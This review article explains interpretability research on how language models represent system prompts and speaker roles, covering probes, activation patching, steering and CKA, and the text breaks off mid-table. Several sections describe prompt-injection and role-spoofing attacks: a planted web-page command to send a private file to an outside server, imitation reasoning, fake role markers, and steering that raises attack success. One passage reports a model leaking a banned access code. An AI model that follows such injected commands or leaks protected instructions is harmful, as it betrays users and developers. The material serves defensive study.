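# At what depth system prompt instructions take hold inside a language model

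## System prompts, layers and what it means for an instruction to take hold

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation with a language model to set how the model should behave. It may give the model a persona, rule out some topics, fix the format of the answers or confine them to one subject. The developer of a shopping assistant, for example, might write a paragraph that names the shop, calls for short replies and excludes medical advice, and that paragraph would come before every customer's first message. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) describe system prompts as the main way practitioners shape a model's behaviour. They add that evaluation generally checks only whether the output complies.

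Interpretability researchers look inside the network instead. A language model is a stack of layers, between 18 and 80 of them in the models that Usama and Chang compared, and each layer turns one set of vectors into the next. Researchers can record and alter these vectors while the model runs, so they can ask how deep in the stack a system prompt takes hold. But "take hold" has at least five meanings, and the layer number in the answer depends heavily on which one a researcher measured.

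### From a list of messages to one row of tokens

A chat appears on screen as a series of separate messages, but the model receives it as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the text into these tokens, and the model's one task is to continue the sequence. *Chat templates*, a programmers' guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

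The programmer supplies a list of messages, each with content and a role, commonly system, user or assistant. A chat template, a formatting recipe that comes with the model, turns the list into one string and inserts control tokens, called role tags, to mark where a role's text begins or ends. In the guide's example, the system message describes a friendly chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template places the system message first and the user's question second, each between a marker that opens the turn and an end marker. It then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there, beginning its reply with "Matey".

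That last marker is usually the final token before the answer, so the model's first word depends directly on the vector at that position, and many experiments take their readings there. Hugging Face warns that if a programmer leaves the marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

Templates can differ even between models built on the same base model, as with Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which use different control tokens. Some templates have no slot for a system prompt. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Language Models Choose Sides* that the template of Google's Gemma-3-27B joins the system text to the user's turn, which may be why that model gave the system text no extra weight in their tests. OpenAI's Harmony format for its open gpt-oss models distinguishes system, developer and user messages, but the code still renders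 them into a single list of tokens.

A role is the labelled source of a stretch of text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes five roles: system, user, assistant, the model's own reasoning, and the output of tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a web browser or a mail client. Text from all five is in a single sequence of tokens, and only the tags, the order and the wording distinguish one role from another.

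### The residual stream and the causal mask

Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, depending on the size of the model. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the stream at any depth as the original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

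A layer has two parts, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write as two additions. Leaving out some rescaling steps, and with x for the vector that enters the layer:

x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors of other tokens)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The vector x″ then enters the next layer. The feed-forward part works on each token separately, and only attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes a weight for every token it can attend to, mixes the contents of those tokens' vectors according to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream.

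The causal mask prevents each token from attending to tokens later in the text. In the notation of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), the attention output at position *i* is a function only of the layer's inputs at positions 1 to *i*.

Suppose the system prompt occupies tokens 1 to 40 and the user's message tokens 41 to 60. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, the vectors at tokens 1 to 40 are the same in every layer whatever the user writes. They therefore can't reflect whether the user went along with the developer's rule, ignored it or tried to talk the model out of it. The instruction can influence the reply only if attention at later tokens copies information about it, either directly from the system prompt's tokens or through tokens in between. An attention head can also copy only what earlier layers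 have computed, so a head in layer 10 can't copy a feature of the instruction that takes twelve layers to form.

A place inside the network has two coordinates, a layer and a token. Layer 14 has different contents at the system prompt's tokens than at the last token before the answer, so saying that an instruction acts at layer 14 leaves out the token. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) separates the two coordinates with layer sweeps, which vary the layer at a fixed token, and position sweeps, which vary the token at a fixed layer. Comparing models also requires relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the model's total number of layers. Layer 14 is halfway up Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, but less than a fifth of the way up Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80.

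### Which instruction should win

A system prompt gets its authority from the instruction hierarchy, a convention that when instructions conflict, the one from the more privileged role wins. Coming first in the text gives it no authority by itself. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) formalises this convention. It ranks sources in the order system, user, conversation history, tool output. An instruction is active unless it conflicts with one from a higher rank, and a compliant response satisfies all the active instructions. Conflict covers both explicit prohibitions and actions that go beyond what the higher-ranked party authorised.

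OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives every policy and instruction an authority level, and the higher level takes priority, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Users can override some of the company's policies. For example, a user who asks to be roasted should generally get the roast, because the policy against abuse is a default with low authority. But neither users nor developers can lift the hard rule against helping someone with a bomb. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026. The new version still has a chain of command for settling conflicts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

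Developers train models to respect such an order of priority, but the results vary widely. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models on direct conflicts between system and user instructions, and the models followed the system instruction in 10% to 96% of trials, depending on the model.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. Ye and colleagues define it as low-privilege content usurping the authority of a more privileged role. The attack is called indirect when the content arrives in outside material that the model has to process. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of an email that contains a command to delete a database. The model should summarise the command as part of the email, and the attack succeeds if the model carries it out. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

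A language model can't tell which words are commands from role tags alone. Yu and colleagues use the term source role for whether a stretch of text counts as an authorised instruction or as data to process, and one of their test items shows that it can change while the labelled role stays the same. "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" and "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76" are both user messages with the same tags, but the sum is an instruction in the first and data in the second. Kariyappa and Suh describe a similar shift in a tool output, where a stranger's email asks when a company will release its next model. If the user wanted a summary of new mail, the email is data. If the user wanted new mail answered, the same email carries an implied instruction to reply with the date, which conflicts with a system rule against sharing project details.

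A model could also process an instruction correctly and then disobey it. Kariyappa and Suh split compliance into three stages, in which the model has to identify the relevant instructions, resolve the conflict between them, and produce a response that follows the resolution. In one of their tests, the system prompt defined a secret access code, "noragrets", and banned it from all responses. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system instructions. The model's written reasoning correctly noted the ban, but its answer translated the instructions into pseudocode and included the access code. Their evidence is the reasoning text, which they treat as a diagnostic clue rather than an infallible record of the computation. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that a model will behave correctly because the right decision is present somewhere inside it.

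### Probes, patches and steering

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of a vector's numbers with a cut-off, that researchers train to recover some property from the vectors at one layer. They run the model on many prompts, record the vectors, fit the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. A common score is AUROC, which is 0.5 at chance and 1.0 for perfect separation. A high score means the property is readable at that layer and token. Ye and colleagues point out that in ordinary chats, text with a user tag also sounds like a user, so a probe that seems to detect the tag may have learned the style instead. To avoid this, they wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags of each of the five roles, so that only the tags differed. Even a probe that avoids this problem shows only that an outside classifier can extract the property, not whether any later layer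 of the model uses it.

Activation patching tests whether later layers use the information in a vector. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) applies it to pairs of prompts that differ in a single keyword. Both prompts list two entries, "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", but the base prompt asks for the value of "glyph" and the source prompt for the value of "fruit". The researchers run the source prompt and store its vectors. They then run the base prompt, replace the vector at the keyword in one chosen layer with the stored one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer switches from "sigma" to "orange", the stored vector carried the difference between the prompts and later layers relied on it. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer switches.

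A patch that swaps the whole vector carries over every difference between the two runs at that site, including unwanted ones, so Yu and colleagues also run patches that swap only the component along one chosen direction. One control used by Pola and Balasubramanian could not have failed. They patched tokens from the list of entries, which are identical in the two prompts, and found a flip rate of zero in every layer. The list comes before the keyword in their prompts, so the causal mask guarantees that its vectors are the same in both runs and that patching them changes nothing.

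Steering needs no second run. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the vector h at some layer with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. The direction is often the average vector over prompts of one kind minus the average over prompts of another, such as those in which a command is an instruction and those in which it is data. Other researchers use the weights of a trained probe as the direction. If α is too large, the output breaks down, sometimes in ways that an automatic scorer counts as success. In one of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' settings, 27.6% of responses counted as following the system prompt, while 98.3% were loops of repeated text. They switched to counting only intelligible answers.

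### Five senses of "take hold"

The weakest claim is that an instruction is readable, meaning that a probe at some layer and token can identify which instruction the prompt contained. This is close to trivial at the instruction's own tokens, because the vectors entering layer 1 nearly identify the words already. The claim is more interesting at later tokens, or when the probed property is less obvious than the wording. Usama and Chang could recover the category of a system prompt (persona, safety, format and so on) at every layer.

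An instruction may also reshape the representations. To measure that, researchers run the same user message with and without the system prompt and compare the vectors layer by layer. Usama and Chang define penetration depth as the share of layers in which the similarity between the two runs drops below a set threshold. This share can be small even when a probe is perfectly accurate, because a probe needs only one direction in which the runs differ, whereas the similarity score depends on the whole pattern of vectors. They found that the category was readable at every layer, but the representations changed substantially in only some of them.

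Attention carries the instruction to later tokens, and after this handover the remaining layers may no longer need the vectors at the instruction's own tokens. Pola and Balasubramanian look for the layer after which patches at those tokens stop changing the answer. They call it the onset because they interpret it as the point where the model has finished reading and begins to execute. But they measured only the depth at which the original tokens stop mattering. A network could pass an instruction on long before acting on it, or start acting on it at other tokens while heads are still copying it.

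When the system prompt and the user conflict, researchers can test whether a model's internal state predicts which instruction it will follow. Balp-Straffon and colleagues predicted this from the vector at the last input token, before the model generated any text, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) also uses probes to locate the layers that encode the decision. Because of the causal mask, this signal can exist only at tokens that come after enough of both instructions for them to conflict. The signal may also partly reflect the choice of test items, since a classifier with no access to the network reached 0.80 on the same task using only the type of conflict, the wording styles and which side held which instruction.

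For anyone who wants to repair a model, an instruction takes hold at a site in the sense that matters if an edit there changes what the model does. Yu and colleagues call a site actionable with respect to a specified edit if that edit has such an effect. In their tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe could distinguish instructions from data in earlier layers, but patches along a direction that separates the two redirected the model's choice of tool only in later ones.

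The five have few fixed relations to one another. If swapping a whole vector flips the answer, the two runs must have differed at that site, so some information was present there, though perhaps in a form that a simple probe would miss. The converse doesn't hold, since a vector can contain information that nothing downstream uses. Steering is even less closely tied to the others, because a strong enough push may work through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use for the purpose. In that case, success shows that steering can change the answer but reveals little about how the model normally reaches it.

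### A four-layer model worked by hand

A toy model shows how the measurements can disagree even when all of them are correct. It has four layers, and each token's residual stream is a single number that starts at 0. One token, the instruction token, stands for the system prompt. Layer 1 writes +1 there if the instruction is "answer yes" and −1 if it is "answer no". Attention in layer 3 multiplies the instruction token's value by five and adds the result to the final token, which is the last position before the reply. Layers 2 and 4 do nothing. After layer 4, the model answers "yes" if the final token's number is positive and "no" if it is negative.

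Suppose a researcher runs a model many times, half with one instruction and half with its opposite. At each token and layer, the researcher trains a probe to recover the instruction from the layer's output value. Separately, the researcher patches in the output value from the same token and layer of a run with the opposite instruction.

| After layer | Instruction token: value | Probe accuracy | Effect of patch | Final token: value | Probe accuracy | Effect of patch |
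|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 or −1 | 100% | answer flips | 0 | 50% | none |
| 2 | +1 or −1 | 100% | answer flips | 0 | 50% | none |
| 3 | +1 or −1 | 100% | none | +5 or −5 | 100% | answer flips |
| 4 | +1 or −1 | 100% | none | +5 or −5 | 100% | answer flips |

Suppose the instruction in a run is "answer yes". If the researcher overwrites the instruction token after layer 2, its value becomes −1, layer 3 adds −5 to the final token, and the model answers "no". If the researcher waits until after layer 3, the final token already holds +5 and no later layer copies the −1 from the instruction token, so the answer stays "yes". If the researcher patches the final token instead, the patch changes nothing before layer 3, because both runs hold 0 there. From layer 3 on, it replaces +5 with −5 and the answer changes to "no".

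A researcher who patched only the instruction token would conclude that the instruction matters early, in layers 1 and 2, while one who patched only the final token would conclude that it matters late, in layers 3 and 4. Both results reflect the same event, the copy in layer 3. A probe at the instruction token would score 100% at every layer and would not detect the copy. Without a system prompt, the final token would hold 0 at every layer, so comparing the two runs at that token shows a change in two of the four layers, a penetration depth of 50% in a crude version of the measure. The layer numbers also depend partly on convention. The table uses the value leaving each layer, and a researcher who patched the value entering each layer would place every change one layer higher.

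Steering gives different results again. In the "answer yes" run, adding α to the instruction token after layer 2 leaves the final token at 5 × (1 + α), so any α below −1 flips the answer. Adding α to the final token after layer 3 gives 5 + α, so α has to be below −5. In a sweep at a fixed strength of −2, the instruction token would appear actionable and the final token inert. Steering can also change the answer at the final token after layer 1, where patching had no effect. If −6 is added there, it stays in the stream, layer 3 adds 5, and the total of −1 makes the model answer "no". Patching has no effect at that site because the instruction hasn't arrived yet, which steering doesn't require.

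Suppose instead that the copying happens in two steps, with layer 2 adding three times the instruction's value to the final token and layer 3 adding twice the value. Patching the instruction token after layer 2 then gives 3 − 2 = +1. The patch lowers the final value from 5 to 1 but doesn't flip the answer, so a flip rate would wrongly suggest that the instruction token has no effect after layer 2. This is a reason to report shifts in the model's output scores as well as flips, as Yu and colleagues do.

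The instruction could also reach the final token through the user's message. Suppose layer 2 copies it to a token in the middle, and layer 3 copies it from there to the final token. After layer 2, patching the instruction token no longer works, and patching the final token doesn't work yet. A researcher who tested only those two tokens would find no sign of the instruction at that layer, because it is in the middle token.

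Real networks show both the crossing curves and hints of such detours. In Llama models, Pola and Balasubramanian found that patches at the keyword stop working at about the depth where patches at the final token begin to work. The final-token patches never became as effective as the keyword patches had been, as one would expect if part of the instruction travels through other tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a comparable handover in the model Apertus, but there the exchanged vectors came from two versions of the model, before and after fine-tuning, reading the same textbook summaries. From layer 14 onward, patches at the text's own tokens had no effect. At layers 14 to 20, patching vectors at the tokens after the text from the original model into the fine-tuned one fully restored the original model's result.

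## How a model represents who is speaking

A network can prioritize a system prompt over a user's message only if it distinguishes which text came from whom. Role tags carry this information, but the style of the text also provides clues. Users mostly write short requests, tool outputs are often web pages or structured data, and a model's own reasoning tends to be clipped and repetitive. In normal use the style and the tag agree, so a network could learn to rely on either. Ye and colleagues built probes to find out which it uses. They concluded that style dominates so completely that the role boundary "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the network's internal vectors. Their evidence that style has an influence is strong, but their evidence that the boundary is missing is weaker because their probes could have missed it.

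### Probes that learn only from the tags

Ye and colleagues trained their probes on the same web text wrapped in each of the five roles' tags, so that the probes couldn't identify the role from writing style. They used 250 passages of 1,024 tokens each, which made about 1,250 sequences per model.

The researchers also had to control for position. Many reasoning models put their reasoning inside the assistant's turn, before the final answer, so text tagged as an answer normally comes later than text with other tags. A probe could therefore learn position instead of role. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler of varying length into the reasoning block before each assistant passage, added matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles, and discarded the filler's vectors. They also excluded the tag tokens, so the probe had to rely on how a tag affects the vectors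 of the text it encloses.

For each layer they trained a separate multinomial logistic regression, a standard classifier for several categories. Given a token's vector h, the probe computes a weighted sum for each role r and converts the sums into probabilities:

s_r = w_r · h + b_r

P(r | h) = exp(s_r) / (sum of exp(s_k) over all roles k)

The probability for "user" is the token's user score, which the paper calls Userness. The reasoning, assistant, tool and system scores work the same way. Because a token's scores add up to 100%, a high user score means a low tool score, even if the tool tag has left a trace.

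Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it was accurate on held-out web passages and could also identify the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, though it had not been trained on any. The conversation test excludes probes that exploit some quirk of the artificial sequences. It can't show that a probe responds to tags rather than style, because the two agree in those conversations. Ye and colleagues report in an online write-up that user and assistant text were easy to separate in every model they tried, but that reasoning was easy to separate in fewer of them. All the roles were especially easy to separate in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and most of their detailed results come from that model.

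### Style against tags

Their main demonstration is a single two-turn conversation in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. At the middle layer, with correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text, and the assistant's answers still had an assistant score of 92%.

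One conversation about tomatoes is weak evidence, so they repeated the test with 200 conversations on four models. They took the user messages from two public collections and had each model write its own replies, so that the assistant text would match that model's style. This time the false tags were tool tags, as they would be in an indirect prompt injection. The table gives the average scores for the user-written text.

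| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

User-written text inside tool tags had user scores well above zero, which would not happen if the network identified the speaker by the tags alone. Text in the assistant's style was even less affected by the tags, with assistant scores of 85% to 98% inside tool tags. The tags still had some effect, since moving user-written text from user tags to tool tags raised its tool score from 4.1% to 19.5% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 0.0% to 9.3% in gpt-oss-20b.

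Ye and colleagues also traced the scores through the layers. In all four models, the curve for falsely tagged text stays close to the curve for correctly tagged text from the early layers on. If later layers enforced the tags, the first curve would drop away from the second at some depth. The curve for untagged text often runs between them, which is expected if a user tag raises the user score a little and a tool tag lowers it a little. So style shapes the role score early, and these probes show no later stage at which the network corrects the score to match the tags. Because each layer has its own probe, though, the curves can't show whether the same direction represents the role in every layer.

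The exact depth may matter more than the curves suggest. In *role confusion sounding like the cause is indistinguishable*, Mogford repeated the experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. But he measured the effect of style as about 87% at layer 8 and only about 67% at layer 12, which he identifies as the layer used in the original study.

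### Early text counts as system text

For system text, position matters more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from their 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100. The system score was close to 100% for the untagged text at the very beginning and fell almost steadily from there, instead of jumping at the real system prompt, which scored about 5%. When the system prompt was in its usual place at the start, the score also dropped quickly with position.

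The probe was trained on every role at the same positions, so it couldn't have learned from its own data that system text comes first. The association between early tokens and system tags must come from the network, which isn't surprising, since system prompts nearly always come first. Ye and colleagues use this association to explain an earlier finding that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. In their account, the later sentences of a long prompt no longer register as system text. The association also fits evidence that models fine-tuned to separate roles can learn to use position as a shortcut.

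The experiment used unusual inputs, however. Scrambled chats with a system prompt in the middle were probably rare in gpt-oss-20b's training data, and the probe had never been trained on untagged text. The first few tokens of any sequence also have hardly any context, which could make their vectors unusual for reasons unrelated to roles. The experiment also covers only one model, and the researchers acknowledge that training in this area varies a lot. The model's behaviour gives the score some support. On 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, the ratio of system score to user score predicted with an AUROC of 0.74 whether the model would follow the user's instruction, compared with 0.59 for a prediction from the number of tokens.

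### Role scores and successful attacks

Prompt injections also succeed more often when the user score is higher. Ye and colleagues had an agent running on gpt-oss-20b summarise a web page that contained a planted command to send a private file to an outside server. The command was identical in all 1,000 trials. Only the short text around it varied, and in many versions that text claimed a source for the command. Before the agent generated its response, the researchers averaged the user score over the command's tokens. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the lowest-scoring group and 70% of trials in the highest-scoring group.

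Versions that named the user as the source had the highest user scores, so the score might only have reflected that claim. A regression that controlled for the claimed role suggests that it reflected more. The coefficient for the user score was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30, so an extra ten percentage points of user score went with odds of success about 1.8 times as high. But the claim to be the user still had a positive coefficient, 0.84, so the score either missed part of what made those versions work or measured it imprecisely.

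An attack that imitates the model's own reasoning showed a similar pattern. Over 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. The imitations had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning. When Ye and colleagues had another model reword the imitations, keeping the argument but not the style, the average score fell to 29% and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. These results are from 2025 models. The researchers say that leading closed models now mostly resist this attack, but they think those models have learned to discount reasoning-like text in general, including their own, and are no better at tracking roles.

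### What the probes could have missed

None of this shows whether the tag is still available elsewhere in the vectors. The probes were trained on neutral web text, which had so little conversational style that training did not penalise them for responding to it. They were then applied to text that was full of it.

A small example shows how a probe can miss a tag that is still encoded in a token's vector. Suppose the vector has just two numbers. A user tag adds 1 to both, and a tool tag subtracts 1 from both. Style affects only the first number: text that sounds like a user adds 5, and neutral text adds nothing. On neutral text the two numbers are equally informative, so a probe might add them to decide between "user" and "tool". Now put user-sounding text in tool tags. The first number is 5 − 1 = 4, the second is −1, and their sum of 3 gives a user probability of 95%. With user tags the sum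 is 6 + 1 = 7 and the probability is 99.9%. The tag barely changes the probe's output, much as in the four real models. But the second number is always +1 in user tags and −1 in tool tags, so a different probe or a later layer could recover the tag without error.

To find such a signal, researchers would have to vary tag and style independently in the training text. Yu and colleagues did something like this for instructions and data, and their probe still separated the two, with an AUROC of about 0.92, after they reversed the link between role and text format. Their probe detects whether text counts as an instruction rather than which tag encloses it, but the result shows that a network can represent a source distinction separately from a surface cue.

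In Ye and colleagues' data, imitation reasoning inside a user message starts with a low reasoning score, which then climbs over the following tokens. This also suggests that something outweighs the style at first, which may be the user tag or just the user's preceding question.

In four models, the probe consistently assigned user-written text to the user and the assistant's answers to the assistant, even without tags, so its scores can't be an accident of unfamiliar text. Tags and style must overlap substantially in the directions the probe uses, and style has the larger effect there. It is still unknown whether the network also keeps a representation of the tag that is less mixed with style, and whether any later layer uses it.

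### Cause or symptom

In the paper, Ye and colleagues changed prompts but never edited a role direction. Rewording an attack lowers its reasoning score, but it also changes other features of the text, and any of those changes could be what stops the attack. Mogford tried to change only the score while keeping the text fixed. He steered the model along the probe's reasoning direction on 16 harmful questions, each with an original and a reworded version of the imitation reasoning, and the attacks' success rate hardly changed.

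Mogford withdrew this apparent refutation after running a positive control. He built a direction from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should have changed the outcome but hardly did. Pushing the reworded attacks towards compliance lowered their success rate from 25% to 19%, when it should have raised it, and pushing the originals towards refusal lowered theirs only from 75% to 62%. Since the set-up could hardly change the outcome even with this direction, it couldn't show that the role direction is irrelevant.

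Patching had the opposite problem. Replacing the original imitation's vectors with those of the reworded one in several layers cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size did just as much damage. Two other observations made him lean towards the score being a by-product. The score no longer predicted success when he compared only attacks in the same style, and about 95% of the difference between the original and reworded vectors lay outside the probe's role directions. The 95% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those directions cover only four of the model's 2,880 dimensions, and a difference in a random direction would leave about 99.9% of its squared length outside them.

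Charles Ye (charlescye on the forum LessWrong) replied that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements" of an internal role feature and that the paper doesn't claim they cause it. His team's early steering results looked good but turned out not to be robust. The team instead supports the causal claim with an approach that economists call instrumental variables. If researchers can't set a variable directly, they look for something that shifts it and affects the outcome in no other way. In the web-page experiment, that is the text around the command. The attack's success can't have caused the score, because the score was measured first. A hidden common cause would have to vary with the real tags when the content stays the same, change with false claims about the source, and influence compliance. Ye argues that anything with these properties is the perceived role or a component of it.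 He concedes that the rewording experiment is harder to defend, because rewording changes many things at once.

The difficulty is with "in no other way", because the surrounding text might also make a command more prominent or make it look like a quoted example, and either could affect the agent's behaviour directly. The coefficient that remained for the claimed role is compatible with such a direct effect. If "a component of role" includes whatever tags change, such as whether text registers as an order, the argument is hard to fault, but it does not establish which of those things the network acts on.

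In *steering role confusion*, participants in the July 2026 cohort of CAMBRIA, a programme hosted by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, directly edited how gpt-oss-20b represents the source of a command. They recorded the model's vectors for a planted command after text that named the user as its source and after text that named a tool. They then subtracted the tool average from the user average and added the difference at layer 11 of 24. A probe at layer 14 confirmed that the user score went up. As they increased the strength of the edit, the attack success rate rose from near zero to nearly 80%. They ran 50 trials at each setting and used random vectors as a control. Steering a user-labelled command in the opposite direction reduced the success rate to almost zero.

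This is better causal evidence than anything in the original paper, and it shows that this edit can work at layer 11. But the direction includes everything the two claims change about the command, not only its apparent source, and it comes from claims in plain text rather than real role tags. The result also doesn't explain the reasoning attack. One of the original authors said that five people had written to report that steering didn't work, and that all five had tried it on that attack.

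### Markers can mislead as well as style

Newer models don't rely on style alone to judge who is speaking. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) quoted a snippet from earlier in a conversation, asked models whether the message containing it was a tool result, and compared the models' scores for "Yes" and "No". In some conversations the content was misleading because one message contained several real turns from different roles. In others the messages were random web text, so style gave no clue, and imitation role markers were misleading instead. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong in the conversations with misleading content but failed on imitation markers, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 erred more often on the content. The results depended on how the researchers worded the question, so they don't establish fixed strengths and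 weaknesses for each model. Attacks that combined both kinds of imitation succeeded in every test on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 in simulated tasks such as handling email and calendars.

Imitation markers shouldn't work, because genuine ones are special tokens that the software never produces from outside text. A network could find the latest genuine marker and read the role word after it. Edelman and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer is enough for this. Their construction also shows why training may not produce this behaviour. It has a parameter η for how much an imitation marker counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a genuine one). In a conversation without imitations, every value of η gives exactly the same internal vectors and answers, so ordinary training data do not favour the secure setting, η = 0.

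The researchers then trained small two-layer models on artificial conversations. After training on correctly marked conversations, the models relied on content, and their attention went mostly to nearby content tokens. Further training on conversations with misleading content corrected this and moved their attention to the role words, but imitation markers then worked as well as real ones. Fine-tuning gave a similar result in the full-size Qwen3.5-27B, which at first got 0% right both on conversations with misleading content and on those with imitations of Qwen's own markers. Training against misleading content raised its accuracy on new cases of that kind to 100% but left it at 0% on imitation markers. Training against imitation markers corrected those errors but did not improve accuracy on misleading content. A model can evidently stop relying on style without starting to rely on the genuine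 tags.

Edelman and colleagues also rebuilt the role probes of Ye and colleagues for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. They tried more than a hundred versions for each model, but even the best were worse at detecting text posing as another role than probes trained on whole conversations made of random tokens. Their best version for Qwen used layer 60, well past the middle of the network. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) retrained such probes on other Qwen and Gemma models and reported AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.82 in an exploratory test. A role score therefore depends on the probe's training text and layer as well as on the model.

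### Speakers within a conversation

Probes trained on single messages may also miss how a network tracks speakers from turn to turn. *Slot Machines* (2026) examined how models distinguish several entities that the user and the assistant take turns describing. Models hold this information in separate parts of the representation, which the paper calls slots. One slot held an entity that the current speaker had described earlier, so it switched between the user's entities and the assistant's as the turns changed. No slot belonged to either speaker throughout. A probe that looks for a fixed "user" direction would miss a code that depends on whose turn it is.

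The speaker can also change while the tag stays the same, for example when a developer assigns the assistant a persona. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared a model's vectors when it answered as the Assistant, played a persona and narrated a character in a story. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a small number of active features. The vectors for story characters lacked the Assistant's core features. Those for personas kept the core features but gradually diverged from the Assistant's vectors over the layers, first in features for the mechanics of the exchange and then in features for behaviour and style.

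## How much different system prompts change the layers

An instruction to answer in JSON or to avoid illegal topics might change a model's vectors much less than a persona does, or not at all. Usama and Chang compared these kinds of prompts on one scale and found that persona and format prompts changed the vectors substantially in about half the layers, while safety prompts did so in fewer than a tenth. They concluded that models detect safety prompts but don't deeply act on them, and that this explains why jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety rules, keep working. The ranking looks solid for the queries they used, but the conclusion about safety doesn't follow from it, partly because those queries were harmless and partly because of what their similarity score leaves out.

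### Centred kernel alignment

The similarity score behind penetration depth is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. At a given layer, the run with the system prompt and the run without it each give a matrix, with a row for each token the two runs share and a column for each dimension. Centring then subtracts from every column its average over the tokens. For centred matrices X and Y, the linear version of the score, from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, is:

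CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In effect, the formula compares the dot products between every pair of tokens in one run with those in the other. The score is 1 if the two sets of dot products differ only by an overall scale factor, and 0 if the two matrices have nothing in common.

CKA stays the same when all the vectors are rotated together. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because they compared separately trained networks, which may store the same feature along different dimensions. Usama and Chang compared a network with itself, so a rotation could be a real change that affects later layers.

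Suppose the user's message has four tokens and each vector has two dimensions. Without a system prompt, the first dimension is 3, 3, −3, −3 over the four tokens and the second is 1, −1, 1, −1. The table gives the CKA for four changes a system prompt might make.

| Change | CKA |
|---|---|
| Add 5 to the second dimension at every token | 1 |
| Reverse the sign of the second dimension at every token | 1 |
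| Replace the second dimension with 1, −1, −1, 1 | 0.988 |
| Replace the first dimension with 3, −3, −3, 3 | 0.012 |

Centring removes the added 5, and reversing a sign counts as a kind of rotation. In the third row, the new pattern is unrelated to the old one, so everything the second dimension encoded about the tokens is lost. That dimension had only a tenth of the total variance, though, so CKA is 36² / (36² + 4²), or 0.988. If the first dimension is lost instead, CKA is 4² / (36² + 4²), or 0.012. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) gives the general rule that the effect of a changed component on CKA grows with the square of its variance.

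### Penetration in 17 models

Usama and Chang tested 17 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 20 system prompts, four in each of five categories, and paired each with 100 general queries covering factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and instruction following. For each system prompt and layer, they calculated the CKA between the runs with and without the prompt, averaged over the 100 queries. A layer counts as changed if this average is below 0.95, the threshold for penetration depth. The category results cover the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

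| Category | Example | Mean penetration | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% | 19.5 |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% | 14.2 |
| Domain | "You are a medical doctor specializing in cardiology." | 26.2% | 24.5 |
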